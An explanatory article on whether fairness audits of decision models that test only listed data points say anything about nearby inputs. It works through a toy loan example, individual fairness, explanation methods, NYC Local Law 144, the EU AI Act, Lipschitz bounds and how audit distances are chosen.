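# Can a model be trusted as fair when fairness is checked only at the data points?

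## What a fairness audit measures, and on which data

Algorithmic fairness is the field that studies whether automated decisions treat people justly, and in particular whether those decisions depend on *sensitive attributes*, such as sex, race or age, when they should not. Banks use models to grant loans, employers to screen applicants, and US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Research grew sharply after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, one of the courts' tools, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The maker of COMPAS replied that the tool was fair and that ProPublica had made statistical errors.

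A *fairness audit* checks one model against a numerical standard of fairness. The auditor gathers a finite set of inputs, the *audit set*, records the model's answer to each, and computes a fairness measure from those answers to compare with the standard. The model will also answer inputs outside the audit set, so the audit's usefulness depends on what the auditor computed and where the inputs came from.

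### Group metrics on ten applicants

In a simple example, a lender's model receives an applicant's features x (yearly income and existing debt, in thousands of dollars) and a sensitive attribute s (group A or group B). The score is income minus twice the debt, plus 6 for members of group A, and the model approves anyone who scores 30 or more. The decision f is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, and y = 1 for an applicant who would repay the loan. Many real models do not take s as an input, but other features can stand in for it. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) gives zip code and graduation year as examples from hiring.

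| Applicant | Income | Debt | Score | Decision | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60 | 8 | 50 | approve | yes |
| A2 | 48 | 5 | 44 | approve | yes |
| A3 | 40 | 6 | 34 | approve | yes |
| A4 | 38 | 6 | 32 | approve | no |
| A5 | 30 | 7 | 22 | reject | no |
| B1 | 58 | 9 | 40 | approve | yes |
| B2 | 45 | 6 | 33 | approve | yes |
| B3 | 40 | 6 | 28 | reject | yes |
| B4 | 34 | 8 | 18 | reject | no |
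| B5 | 28 | 5 | 18 | reject | no |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

|P(f = 1 | s = A) − P(f = 1 | s = B)|

The lender approves four of five applicants in group A and two of five in group B, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. *Equal opportunity* compares approval rates only among people who would repay:

|P(f = 1 | y = 1, s = A) − P(f = 1 | y = 1, s = B)|

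Here the rates are 3/3 and 2/3, a gap of about 0.33. *Equal accuracy* compares how often the model is right:

|P(f = y | s = A) − P(f = y | s = B)|

The model makes one mistake in each group, so both accuracies are 0.8 and the gap is zero. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would pass this lender, even though the model approved a group A applicant who would default (A4) and refused a group B applicant who would repay (B3).

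Both groups in the table repay at the same rate, three in five, so an error-free model would reduce all three gaps to zero. If the rates differed, an error-free model would have a demographic parity gap equal to the difference, and the auditor would have to choose which metric matters. Demographic parity requires only decisions and group membership, while the other two metrics also require y, which a lender never observes for the people it turned away.

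### Individual fairness

Group metrics are averages, and an average can look fine while particular people fare badly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave examples in which the groups' rates match and yet the outcome is blatantly unfair to an individual, such as a firm that deals with the "wrong" members of a group, possibly to prove a point. Their alternative is *individual fairness*: similar people should receive similar decisions. Formally, the model M assigns each person x a probability distribution Mx over outcomes, and for every pair of people x and x′

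D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ d(x, x′).

The d on the right is the distance between the two people under some measure of similarity for the task. The D on the left is the distance between their outcomes. For a decision with two outcomes, one natural choice of D is the difference between the two people's chances of approval. Two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may then differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of approval.

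Applicants A3 and B3 have the same income and debt, but the distance between their outcomes is 1. If the similarity measure ignores group membership, the distance between the applicants is 0, so the lender fails. The result could change under a different measure. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the measure.

The condition is strict for yes-or-no models, because D is always 0 or 1 and any two people less than 1 apart must therefore receive the same decision. Real applicants tend to form a chain of near neighbours from the clearly creditworthy to the clearly not, and a fixed cut-off breaks the condition by separating two neighbours somewhere along it. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the model randomise, so that the chance of approval can fall gradually. An auditor of an ordinary lender can apply the condition to the score instead of the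 decision.

Dwork and colleagues also showed that individual fairness implies demographic parity if and only if the earthmover distance between the groups is small. This distance is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that members of one group would have to move to turn it into the other. When the groups differ a lot on the relevant features, a model can treat similar people alike and still approve the groups at very different rates.

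### Explanations as evidence

Auditors also look at explanations of single decisions. A *feature-importance score* represents how much a feature contributed to one decision. One way to compute it is the gradient method, which takes the *local sensitivity*, the derivative of the model's output with respect to the feature at that applicant's data. A yes-or-no decision has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the auditor differentiates the underlying score. For the lender this gives 1 for income, −2 for debt and, with group A coded as 1 and group B as 0, 6 for the sensitive attribute. Another method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs no access to the model's formula. It generates altered copies of the applicant, collects the model's outputs for them, and fits a simple model, usually linear, that gives more weight to copies closer to the applicant. The simple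 model's coefficients are the feature-importance scores.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It takes the difference between this applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when it is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. With the ten applicants as the reference group, the average score is 31.9 and B3 scores 28, a shortfall of 3.9. Income accounts for −2.1, debt for +1.2 and membership of group B for −3. The sensitive attribute has the largest share, which an auditor would take as a sign that the model discriminates. Auditors commonly read a share near zero for the sensitive attribute, across the whole audit set, as a sign that the model does not rely on it.

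A *counterfactual explanation* is a nearby input that would have received the favourable decision. For example, B3 would have received the loan with a debt of 5 instead of 6. The *recourse cost* is the distance from a rejected person's data to the nearest counterfactual. Measured as the total change in thousands of dollars, it is 1 for B3, 6 for B4, 7 for B5 and 4 for A5. Auditors average these costs by group and treat roughly equal averages as a sign of fairness, reasoning that neither group then has to change more to reverse a refusal. The averages are 4 for group A and about 4.7 for group B. The difference is fairly small for a model that gives group A six extra points, because group B's average includes B3, who was rejected only for lack of those points.

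### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. For each sex category, each race or ethnicity category and each combination of the two, the auditor computes a selection rate and an *impact ratio*, which is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the category that scores above the sample's median. The law covers hiring and promotion, but the same calculations apply to credit.

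By that formula, the lender's impact ratio for group B is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. US federal agencies have long used a four-fifths rule of thumb, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no threshold. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action whatever the ratio is, although ordinary anti-discrimination laws still apply.

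The same document requires an audit to use historical data, meaning data from the tool's actual use on candidates. Several employers may pool their records, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. The auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP has set no requirements for test data. The auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and must not infer a candidate's race or sex when the candidate did not state it.

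In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some audits measured only test data that had little to do with any applicant. In one case the auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function, and in another every group had an identical selection rate.

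Recorded decisions are also incomplete, with race or sex information missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far this could shift a group's selection rate. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *b* advanced, and *m* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between b/(a + m) and (b + m)/(a + m), on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to it. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, and another 20 applicants gave no sex. The reported impact ratio for women is 0.8, which just meets the rule of thumb, but the bounds run from 0.67 to 1. Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 because of missing data. If the unknown applicants resemble the known ones, which seems more realistic, the figure drops to 28%, which is still concerning.

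Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller. According to that report, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The law was still in force in November 2026, when Legal 500 listed New York City among the places with bias rules for hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

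### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, names no metric. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. These include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, so the lender's model would fall under the Act if it operated in Europe.

Two articles of the EU AI Act bear on fairness audits. Article 10 requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data sets must be "sufficiently representative" and have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Article 15, as the European Commission publishes it, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems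 to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, to be protected against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong.

Article 15 therefore covers more than the developer's data sets, but it treats odd inputs as a matter of reliability and security. It mentions bias only in connection with feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning after release takes in its own biased outputs. Neither article requires a decision to stay fair when an applicant's data change slightly, or specifies how large a change would count.

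None of this binds lenders yet. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in products covered by EU product-safety law have until 2 August 2028. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a system on the market before the new date must meet the requirements only if its design changes substantially afterwards, with a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems that public authorities use. A private lender that launches a model in 2026 and doesn't substantially change its design may never have to meet Articles 10 and 15 for it.

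The same regulation makes audits somewhat easier. Its new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Auditors in New York have no equivalent remedy for applicants whose group they do not know. For systems outside the high-risk category, and for companies that only use a high-risk system, Article 4a permits such processing but creates no duty to look for bias.

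### The inputs beside the list

All these checks start from a list of people. Individual fairness applies to "every pair", but Dwork and colleagues took this to cover real individuals, not the "potentially huge set of all possible encodings" of individuals. They added that anyone who has only a subsample also faces the problem of extrapolating from it. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), it is information-theoretically impossible for a sampling-based approach to guarantee the condition for all pairs. LIME and SHAP query the model on altered inputs, but only a finite number of them, and they give the auditor one set of scores per listed applicant.

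The model approves a member of group B with an income of 45 and a debt of 6, and rejects one with an income of 40 and the same debt. The lender's table has a row for each of them but none for an income of 42. Many models would make the same ten decisions on the table's rows but a different decision at 42, and any metric computed only from those ten decisions would be the same for all of them. What does a fair result on the listed inputs establish about nearby inputs?

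## Fairness at the data points and fairness around them

Answering that takes some notation. Let x again be a person's ordinary features and s the sensitive attribute, now coded as 0 or 1. The model's output f(x, s) is either a decision (0 or 1) or a score between 0 and 1. The *gap* at x is the change in output when s alone switches:

g(x) = |f(x, 1) − f(x, 0)|

An auditor with access to the model can measure the gap at any x with two queries, whichever group the real person belongs to.

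Suppose the audit set contains the inputs x₁, …, xₙ and the auditor tolerates a gap of up to ε. The model has *pointwise fairness* if g(xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i. It has *neighbourhood fairness* with radius r if g(x) ≤ ε for every x within distance r of some xᵢ. Neighbourhood fairness implies pointwise fairness, because each xᵢ lies in its own neighbourhood. The converse is false, and the lender that adds 6 points for group A is a counterexample.

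For seven of the lender's ten applicants (A1, A2, A5, B1, B2, B4 and B5), switching the group leaves the decision unchanged. If fairness is checked only at these seven points, the gap is 0 at each and the lender passes with ε = 0. B2 has an income of 45 and a debt of 6. Someone with the same income and a debt of 8 would score 29 in group B and be rejected, but would score 35 in group A and be approved. If distance is the total change in thousands of dollars, the lender has neighbourhood fairness around these seven people up to a radius of 1.5, but not at any larger radius.

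Group metrics also have a neighbourhood version, which requires the fairness condition to hold however each audited person moves within the radius. Among all ten applicants, the demographic parity gap is 0.4. Suppose each income can move by up to 4 thousand dollars. If A4 earns 4 thousand less and B3 earns 4 thousand more, the model approves three people in each group and the gap is 0. If instead only B2's income changes, falling by 4 thousand, the model approves four people in group A and one in group B, and the gap is 0.6.

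Some audits compare each person with the most similar people in the dataset. This check is still pointwise, so the auditor never queries the model at an income of 42. With distance as before, A4's two nearest neighbours are A3 and B3, both 2 away, and the next nearest is B4 at 6. The model approves A4 and A3 and rejects B3, so A4 gets the same decision as half of its neighbours. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, proves that a person's neighbours stay the same if everyone's data shift by less than a quarter of the difference between those two distances, here 1 thousand dollars. Larger errors in the data can replace a neighbour and change the audit's result even though the model's outputs stay the same.

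Versions of individual fairness also differ in how many inputs they cover. The general form limits how much the output may change per unit of distance to a constant L. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that a model satisfies it exactly when, for every distance ρ, no move of at most ρ changes anyone's output by more than Lρ. *SenSeI* (2020) gives a version that limits the largest change in output within one fixed radius of one person. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, call this *local* individual fairness and point out that it does not establish fair treatment of people the auditor has not seen. The *global* version covers every possible input.

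If the similarity measure ignores s, local individual fairness at each audited point gives neighbourhood fairness with a tolerance of 2ε instead of ε. For any x near an audited point, f(x, 1) and f(x, 0) both lie within ε of the audited output, so they lie within 2ε of each other.

Text classifiers can fail in the same way as the lender. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2024) starts from pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "actor" and "actress". It then replaces other words with near-synonyms, for example "talk" with "discuss" in one sentence and with "chat" in the other. A classifier that had treated a pair alike could then give the two sentences different answers. The paper searches for wordings that cause this, so it shows that they exist but not how often a user would write one.

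### Four changes that go by the name of perturbation

Researchers use "perturbation" for several different changes, and a model's stability under one of them is often no evidence of its stability under another.

**Switching the sensitive attribute** changes s and leaves x alone. *Fairify* (2022), a method for verifying neural networks, defines a network as individually fair if no two inputs that differ only in protected attributes receive different decisions. This definition uses no distance. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2023) gets a similar effect by setting the distance between the attribute's values to zero, so a switch adds no distance however the dataset codes the groups.

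A second definition in *Fairify* requires that two people receive the same decision even if they differ in s and slightly in the other features, x. This is stricter than neighbourhood fairness, which compares the two groups at the same x. A lender with a fixed cut-off fails this test, as it fails individual fairness, even if it ignores group membership. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, therefore test only inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

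Checking fairness away from the data points can mean testing the model on inputs that describe no real person. Wicker and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old billionaire who applies for a small business loan. Changing only the sex in a record that lists someone as male and a husband may also produce a combination that the dataset does not contain. Models tend to be unreliable where training data are sparse, so a large gap in predictions at such an input may harm nobody, and a small one is weak evidence that the model treats real applicants fairly.

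**Changing the model itself** alters f but leaves every input the same, as when a vendor retrains a model after an audit. The audit result applies only to the version the auditor queried. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) connects this kind of change to shifts in the data, arguing that for any such shift, some change in the model's weights produces the same training loss. But training loss is an average, and two changes with the same average effect can treat a given applicant quite differently. A test that alters the weights therefore cannot replace one that alters the applicant's data.

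A shift in the mix of applicants changes neither the inputs nor the model. The lender approves group A at a rate of 0.8 and group B at 0.4, so the overall approval rate is 0.8 − 0.4π when group B makes up a share π of applicants. Taturyan and colleagues show that a shift in the mix can change this overall rate by at most the demographic parity gap, which stays at 0.4 whatever the mix.

### A small slope and a large step

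Local sensitivity looks like a cheap measure of the effect of a switch, since it needs only one input per person. For some models it fails completely. Consider a model whose output depends on s alone:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(s − 0.5)))

The curve is nearly flat around s = 0 and s = 1 and climbs steeply around s = 0.5. Its derivative is 20 · f(s) · (1 − f(s)). At s = 0 the output is about 0.000045, so the derivative is about 0.0009, and by symmetry it is the same at s = 1. Every real person has s = 0 or s = 1, so an auditor who computed the local sensitivity for a million people would get about 0.0009 every time. But switching s from 0 to 1 changes the output by 0.9999, about 1,100 times as much.

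A derivative describes an infinitesimal change, but a sensitive attribute changes in a full step from 0 to 1. The effect of that step is the integral of the derivative from 0 to 1. Nearly all of that integral comes from values near s = 0.5, where the slope reaches 5 and there are no data. The lender's score, by contrast, is linear in s, so its derivative and the effect of the full step are both 6, and the gradient method happened to give the right answer.

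The derivative exists only because developers code a category as a number and let the model treat it as continuous. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, argue for abandoning derivatives as explanations of non-linear models and reporting the change in prediction over a stated step instead. For a categorical feature, this change is the prediction with one category minus the prediction with a reference category. With two groups, its absolute value is the gap g(x).

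Neural networks can have this problem too. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues report networks whose outputs vary with a sensitive feature even though their local sensitivity to it at the training points is very low. Querying the model twice per person, changing only that feature, would reveal this, at least for the people in the dataset.

### What smoothness adds

To carry the result from listed people to others, the auditor needs a limit on how fast the output can change with the ordinary features. Suppose that for each fixed value of s, and for all x and x′,

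|f(x, s) − f(x′, s)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

The smallest L for which this holds is the *Lipschitz constant* of the model in x. Now let x lie within r of an audited point xᵢ. Compared with xᵢ, the output for s = 1 can be at most Lr higher, and the output for s = 0 at most Lr lower. Therefore

f(x, 1) − f(x, 0) ≤ f(xᵢ, 1) − f(xᵢ, 0) + 2Lr.

The same argument with the groups exchanged covers the opposite sign, which gives

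g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + 2Lr.

The factor is 2 because the two outputs can move in opposite directions. If one group's score rises at rate L as x moves away from xᵢ and the other's falls at rate L, a gap of 0 at xᵢ becomes exactly 2Lr at distance r, so the factor cannot be improved in general. The argument requires no smoothness in s, because the auditor has queried both values of s.

With L = 5, the steepest slope of the curve above, and r = 0.01, the bound adds 0.1 to the audited gap. If the audited gap at a data point is 0.02, nobody within 0.01 of that point faces a gap above 0.12.

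A similar bound holds for group averages. Jiang and colleagues show that the difference between two groups' average outputs on new data is at most the difference on the old data plus the shift in each group's average. If the new data is the old data with each person moved by at most r, each average shifts by at most Lr, so the difference again grows by at most 2Lr.

All this covers only people close to an audited point. To cover every possible applicant, the audit needs a point within distance r of each one. Suppose there are ten features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the distance between two people is their largest difference in any one feature. With r = 0.01, each point covers a cube of side 0.02. Filling the space takes 50 cubes along each feature, or 50¹⁰ (about 10¹⁷) in total. No arrangement needs fewer, since each cube fills only 0.02¹⁰ of the volume. At two queries per point and a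 million queries per second, the audit would take about 6,000 years.

| Radius r | Points needed for ten features | Added to the audited gap (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 million | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | 0.1 |

An audit with 9.8 million points is feasible, but for people between those points it guarantees only that two outputs differ by at most 1, which is true of any two outputs between 0 and 1. Covering everything within 0.1 of even one applicant, at a spacing that adds only 0.1 to the bound on the difference in outputs, takes 10¹⁰ points.

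An auditor who chooses each query based on the previous answers gains little when the model is fair. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies how many queries it takes to find the highest value of an unknown function and prove the answer correct to within ε, when L is known. If the function is constant, a single query finds the maximum, but proving it takes roughly (L/ε)ᵈ queries in d dimensions, because the function could rise by more than ε in any untested region. The gap g is a function of this kind, and it is constant for a perfectly fair model, whose gap is 0 everywhere. Functions that lie well below their maximum in most places need fewer queries, so establishing the worst gap of an unfair model can take far fewer queries than proving that a fair model is fair.

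The exponent may be smaller than the number of features. Incomes, debts and savings are correlated, and real applicants may occupy only a thin part of the ten-dimensional space. Benning (2025) notes in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* that for data on a lower-dimensional surface, the number of points needed grows with the dimension of the surface. On a three-dimensional surface, the 50¹⁰ points would shrink to on the order of 50³, or 125,000. But the auditor would have to know where that surface lies, and the guarantee would not cover anyone off it.

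### Who could vouch for the smoothness

Every figure above depends on a value for L. Without one, the gap could be 0 at any finite number of points and still be close to 1 between them. Fairness at the data points is therefore enough to trust the model as fair only if someone can also vouch for the model's smoothness, and it is not obvious who could.

The audit set gives the auditor only a lower bound on L, the steepest slope between sampled points. Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that L is a maximum over the whole space, so no upper bound is possible while some inputs remain unsampled. Suppose an ordinary feature has the same steep curve as s did above, and the auditor samples it at 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The steepest slope in the sample is about 0.02, while the true L is 5. With the sampled slope, the added term for r = 0.01 would be 0.0004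 instead of 0.1.

Even with the model's weights, the developer may be unable to compute its Lipschitz constant efficiently. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that under a standard conjecture no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a tight estimate for ReLU networks, a common type whose units output either zero or their input. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three-layer networks it is NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant to within any constant factor.

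These worst-case hardness results rule out a fast running time in general, but integer programming can still compute the constant exactly, as the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes. Developers can also use an upper bound, which is safe even when it is loose, but a looser bound requires a finer grid. If the true constant is 5 and the developer can only prove a bound of 50, the radius must shrink to 0.001 to keep the added term at 0.1, and the grid for ten features needs 10¹⁰ times as many points as it would with the true constant.

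A vendor could simply state its model's Lipschitz constant, but the stated value might be wrong. Lange, Linder and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions*, describe the same problem in private data analysis. A client submits a function to run on confidential records, and the data holder needs the function's Lipschitz constant to decide how much noise to add. The client may be mistaken, since even specialists have underestimated the constants of functions as simple as sums, or may lie to get at the records. A vendor whose model is under audit has a similar motive to understate the constant.

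Lange and colleagues enforce the smoothness instead of trusting the client. Their *filter* is a program between the user and the function that makes extra queries for each request and returns the values of a nearby function that is smooth with high probability. If the original function is already smooth, the filter returns its values unchanged. A lender could in principle put such a filter in front of its model, and the audit would then apply to the filtered decisions. The obstacle is the number of queries per answer, which grows exponentially with the number of features when the range of the function's values has no limit. With a small fixed range, it grows only polynomially.

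Many lenders' models have no finite L. According to Zhao and colleagues, tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are the preferred choice for tabular data. Such a model divides the input space into boxes. Its output is the same throughout each box and jumps at the edges. A jump over a vanishingly small distance is steeper than any finite slope, so the bound never applies to a neighbourhood that contains an edge. But one query gives the output for a whole box. In a small loan example from Zhao and colleagues, with income, race and age as features, three trees give only 24 combinations of paths. An auditor who can read the trees could check every combination, which amounts to a proof over the region.

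## Which changes to a person's data should count

Neighbourhood fairness depends on a distance, and so far the distance used for the lender has been the total change in thousands of dollars. This treats a thousand dollars of income and a thousand dollars of debt as equal, although the model gives one point for the income and deducts two for the debt. The lender was fair up to a radius of 1.5 around the seven applicants whose decisions do not depend on their group. An auditor could reasonably give debt twice the weight, which would double that radius to 3. The lender would then pass an audit at radius 2 that it fails under the original distance.

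### Choosing a distance

Dwork and colleagues wanted the similarity measure to be public and open to continual refinement, and they thought obtaining one was among the hardest parts of their framework. Fifteen years later, Maity reports that measures for specific tasks are still rarely available.

One option is to ask people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) argues that experts find it hard to say how similar two people are, but much easier to say who is equally deserving. Their answers form a graph that links equally deserving people. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, instead ask whether person i is more similar to j or to k, and fit a distance to the answers. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, approximates the similarity measure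 by asking a human arbiter a limited number of questions, assuming that the arbiter knows the field and has no explicit biases.

People agree only moderately on which defendants are similar. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, had ten annotators judge 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data, with race left off the profiles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement on which pairs were similar was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs. The tolerance ε is evidently as much a human choice as the distance. Sixty other people judged how far apart the risk scores of two similar defendants could acceptably be. The median respondent's fitted tolerance, meaning the gap they had an even chance of accepting, was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each group of respondents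 judged defendants of its own race, so the difference could come from the respondents or from the defendants, and on a stricter summary of the same answers it could be chance.

People also disagree about which features belong in the measure. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, showed 234 participants 14 pairs of Maryland defendants with similar criminal records, one rated low-risk and the other high-risk. Some participants saw only the criminal history, while others also saw race, sex or age. The extra feature did not significantly change how often participants called the outcome fair. The paper nevertheless recommends counting age and sex and ignoring race. It justifies counting age with participants' written comments and US law.

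When no judges are available, auditors usually scale the features and combine the differences. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) does this in two ways on credit data. One takes the largest weighted difference in any single feature. The other is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)),

where the matrix M holds a weight for each feature and for each pair of features, so that correlated features do not count twice.

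The same formula can produce a distance that ignores differences linked to the sensitive attribute. Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, choose M so that movement along sensitive directions adds no distance. *Black Loans Matter* (2020) describes how to find such a direction for lending by fitting a linear model that predicts race from the other features and taking the direction in which its prediction changes fastest. Suppose this direction is (0.6, 0.8) for two scaled features. Two applicants who differ by (3, 4) are 5 apart in ordinary distance, but their learned distance is 0 because the whole difference lies along the sensitive direction. Two who differ by (4, −3) are also 5 apart, and their learned distance stays 5 because the difference is perpendicular to that direction.

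One method fits a direction in the data that predicts race and ignores differences between people along it. This catches a model that uses zip code as a stand-in for race, which changing only the sensitive attribute s would miss. But the direction may include legitimate information. If income differs between the groups, the direction will point partly along income, and two applicants with quite different incomes may count as the same. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) avoids predicting race and starts from a set of people whom somebody has already judged comparable. It attributes the main variation among them to the sensitive attributes and removes it, so it works only as well as that judgement.

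*Consistency* compares a person with the k nearest people in the dataset. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) lists it among the three best-known measures of individual fairness and warns that choosing the distance takes deep knowledge of the application. Because consistency fixes the number of neighbors instead of a radius, the nearest people may be far away where the data is sparse.

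The choice of distance matters more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) measured individual fairness under several distances in a hiring task and a fraud-detection task. The distance hardly mattered in hiring, but in fraud detection the Bray–Curtis distance gave a different result from the others. Repeating an audit under two or three defensible distances takes little work, and a verdict that changes with the distance is weak evidence about the model.

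### People on either side of a cut-off

A lender might ignore group membership and approve anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 30. It would refuse someone at 29.99 and approve someone at 30. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that every fixed yes-or-no rule gives different decisions to some nearly identical people, provided that it approves some people and rejects others and that the features can vary continuously. Every such model therefore fails a strict test of individual fairness on decisions, whether or not the model is fair.

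Randomising restores the condition, as Dwork and colleagues intended, but the method matters. Suppose the model gives each applicant a probability of approval f(x). The lender can draw one random threshold r between 0 and 1 for everybody and approve those with f(x) ≥ r. Applicants with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.52 then receive different decisions in only 2% of draws. But because one draw decides every application, the total number of approvals can vary widely. Separate draws for each applicant keep the total steady, but two applicants with probabilities near 0.5 then get different decisions about half the time, however alike they are. Wu and colleagues construct a compromise that gives most close pairs the same decision and approximately preserves the totals. They also point out that a randomised model may give the same person different answers on different occasions, which does not fit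 an intuitive idea of fairness.

Ordinary people may accept some cut-offs that the formal condition rules out. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants who saw only the criminal histories called the opposite ratings fair in 54% of cases. In one pair, both defendants had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Participants may have thought the extra conviction justified the difference, in which case the measure overstated how similar the defendants were, or they may accept that a line must fall somewhere. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

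An auditor can avoid relying on a cut-off by testing scores instead of decisions, but the result then depends on the scale of the scores. Shah took a model trained on the COMPAS data and shrank all its scores towards 0.5. At the strongest setting, the share of similar pairs whose scores differed by more than the tolerance fell from 22% to zero, while every decision at a cut-off of 0.5 stayed the same. The Brier loss, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose from 0.211 to 0.244. A score test therefore also needs a check of predictive quality or of how many people have scores near the cut-off.

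The other way to avoid the problem is to compare groups at the same x, as the gap g(x) does. The honest lender has a gap of 0 everywhere, including at 29.99. The lender that adds 6 points for group A in effect has two cut-offs, 24 for group A and 30 for group B. Everyone whose income minus twice the debt lies between them has a gap of 1, including A3, A4 and B3. So the cut-off objection applies to a strict comparison of different people's decisions but not to neighbourhood fairness as defined here. However, a comparison at the same x detects only the model's direct use of s, so a lender that relies on zip code would pass.

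### Inputs that no real person produces

A developer might dismiss a failed test by arguing that nobody matches the input, as with the three-year-old billionaire, so the decision harms nobody. *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, acknowledges that automatic test generators do not guarantee realistic inputs. *Latent Imitator* (2023) generates test cases that are likely to appear in the population, arguing that these better reveal unfairness in the real world.

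The developer's reply is correct for some inputs, but it covers fewer inputs than it seems to. An income of 42 is missing from the lender's table, but it lies between incomes that are in the table and is clearly realistic. Most inputs in a small neighbourhood around a real person are like this.

Input errors also cause models to judge real people on inputs the data do not cover. If a clerk types 8 instead of 6 for B2's debt, B2 loses the loan, while a member of group A with the same figures and the same typing error keeps it. Larger errors, such as entering an income in dollars instead of thousands, produce inputs that resemble no applicant.

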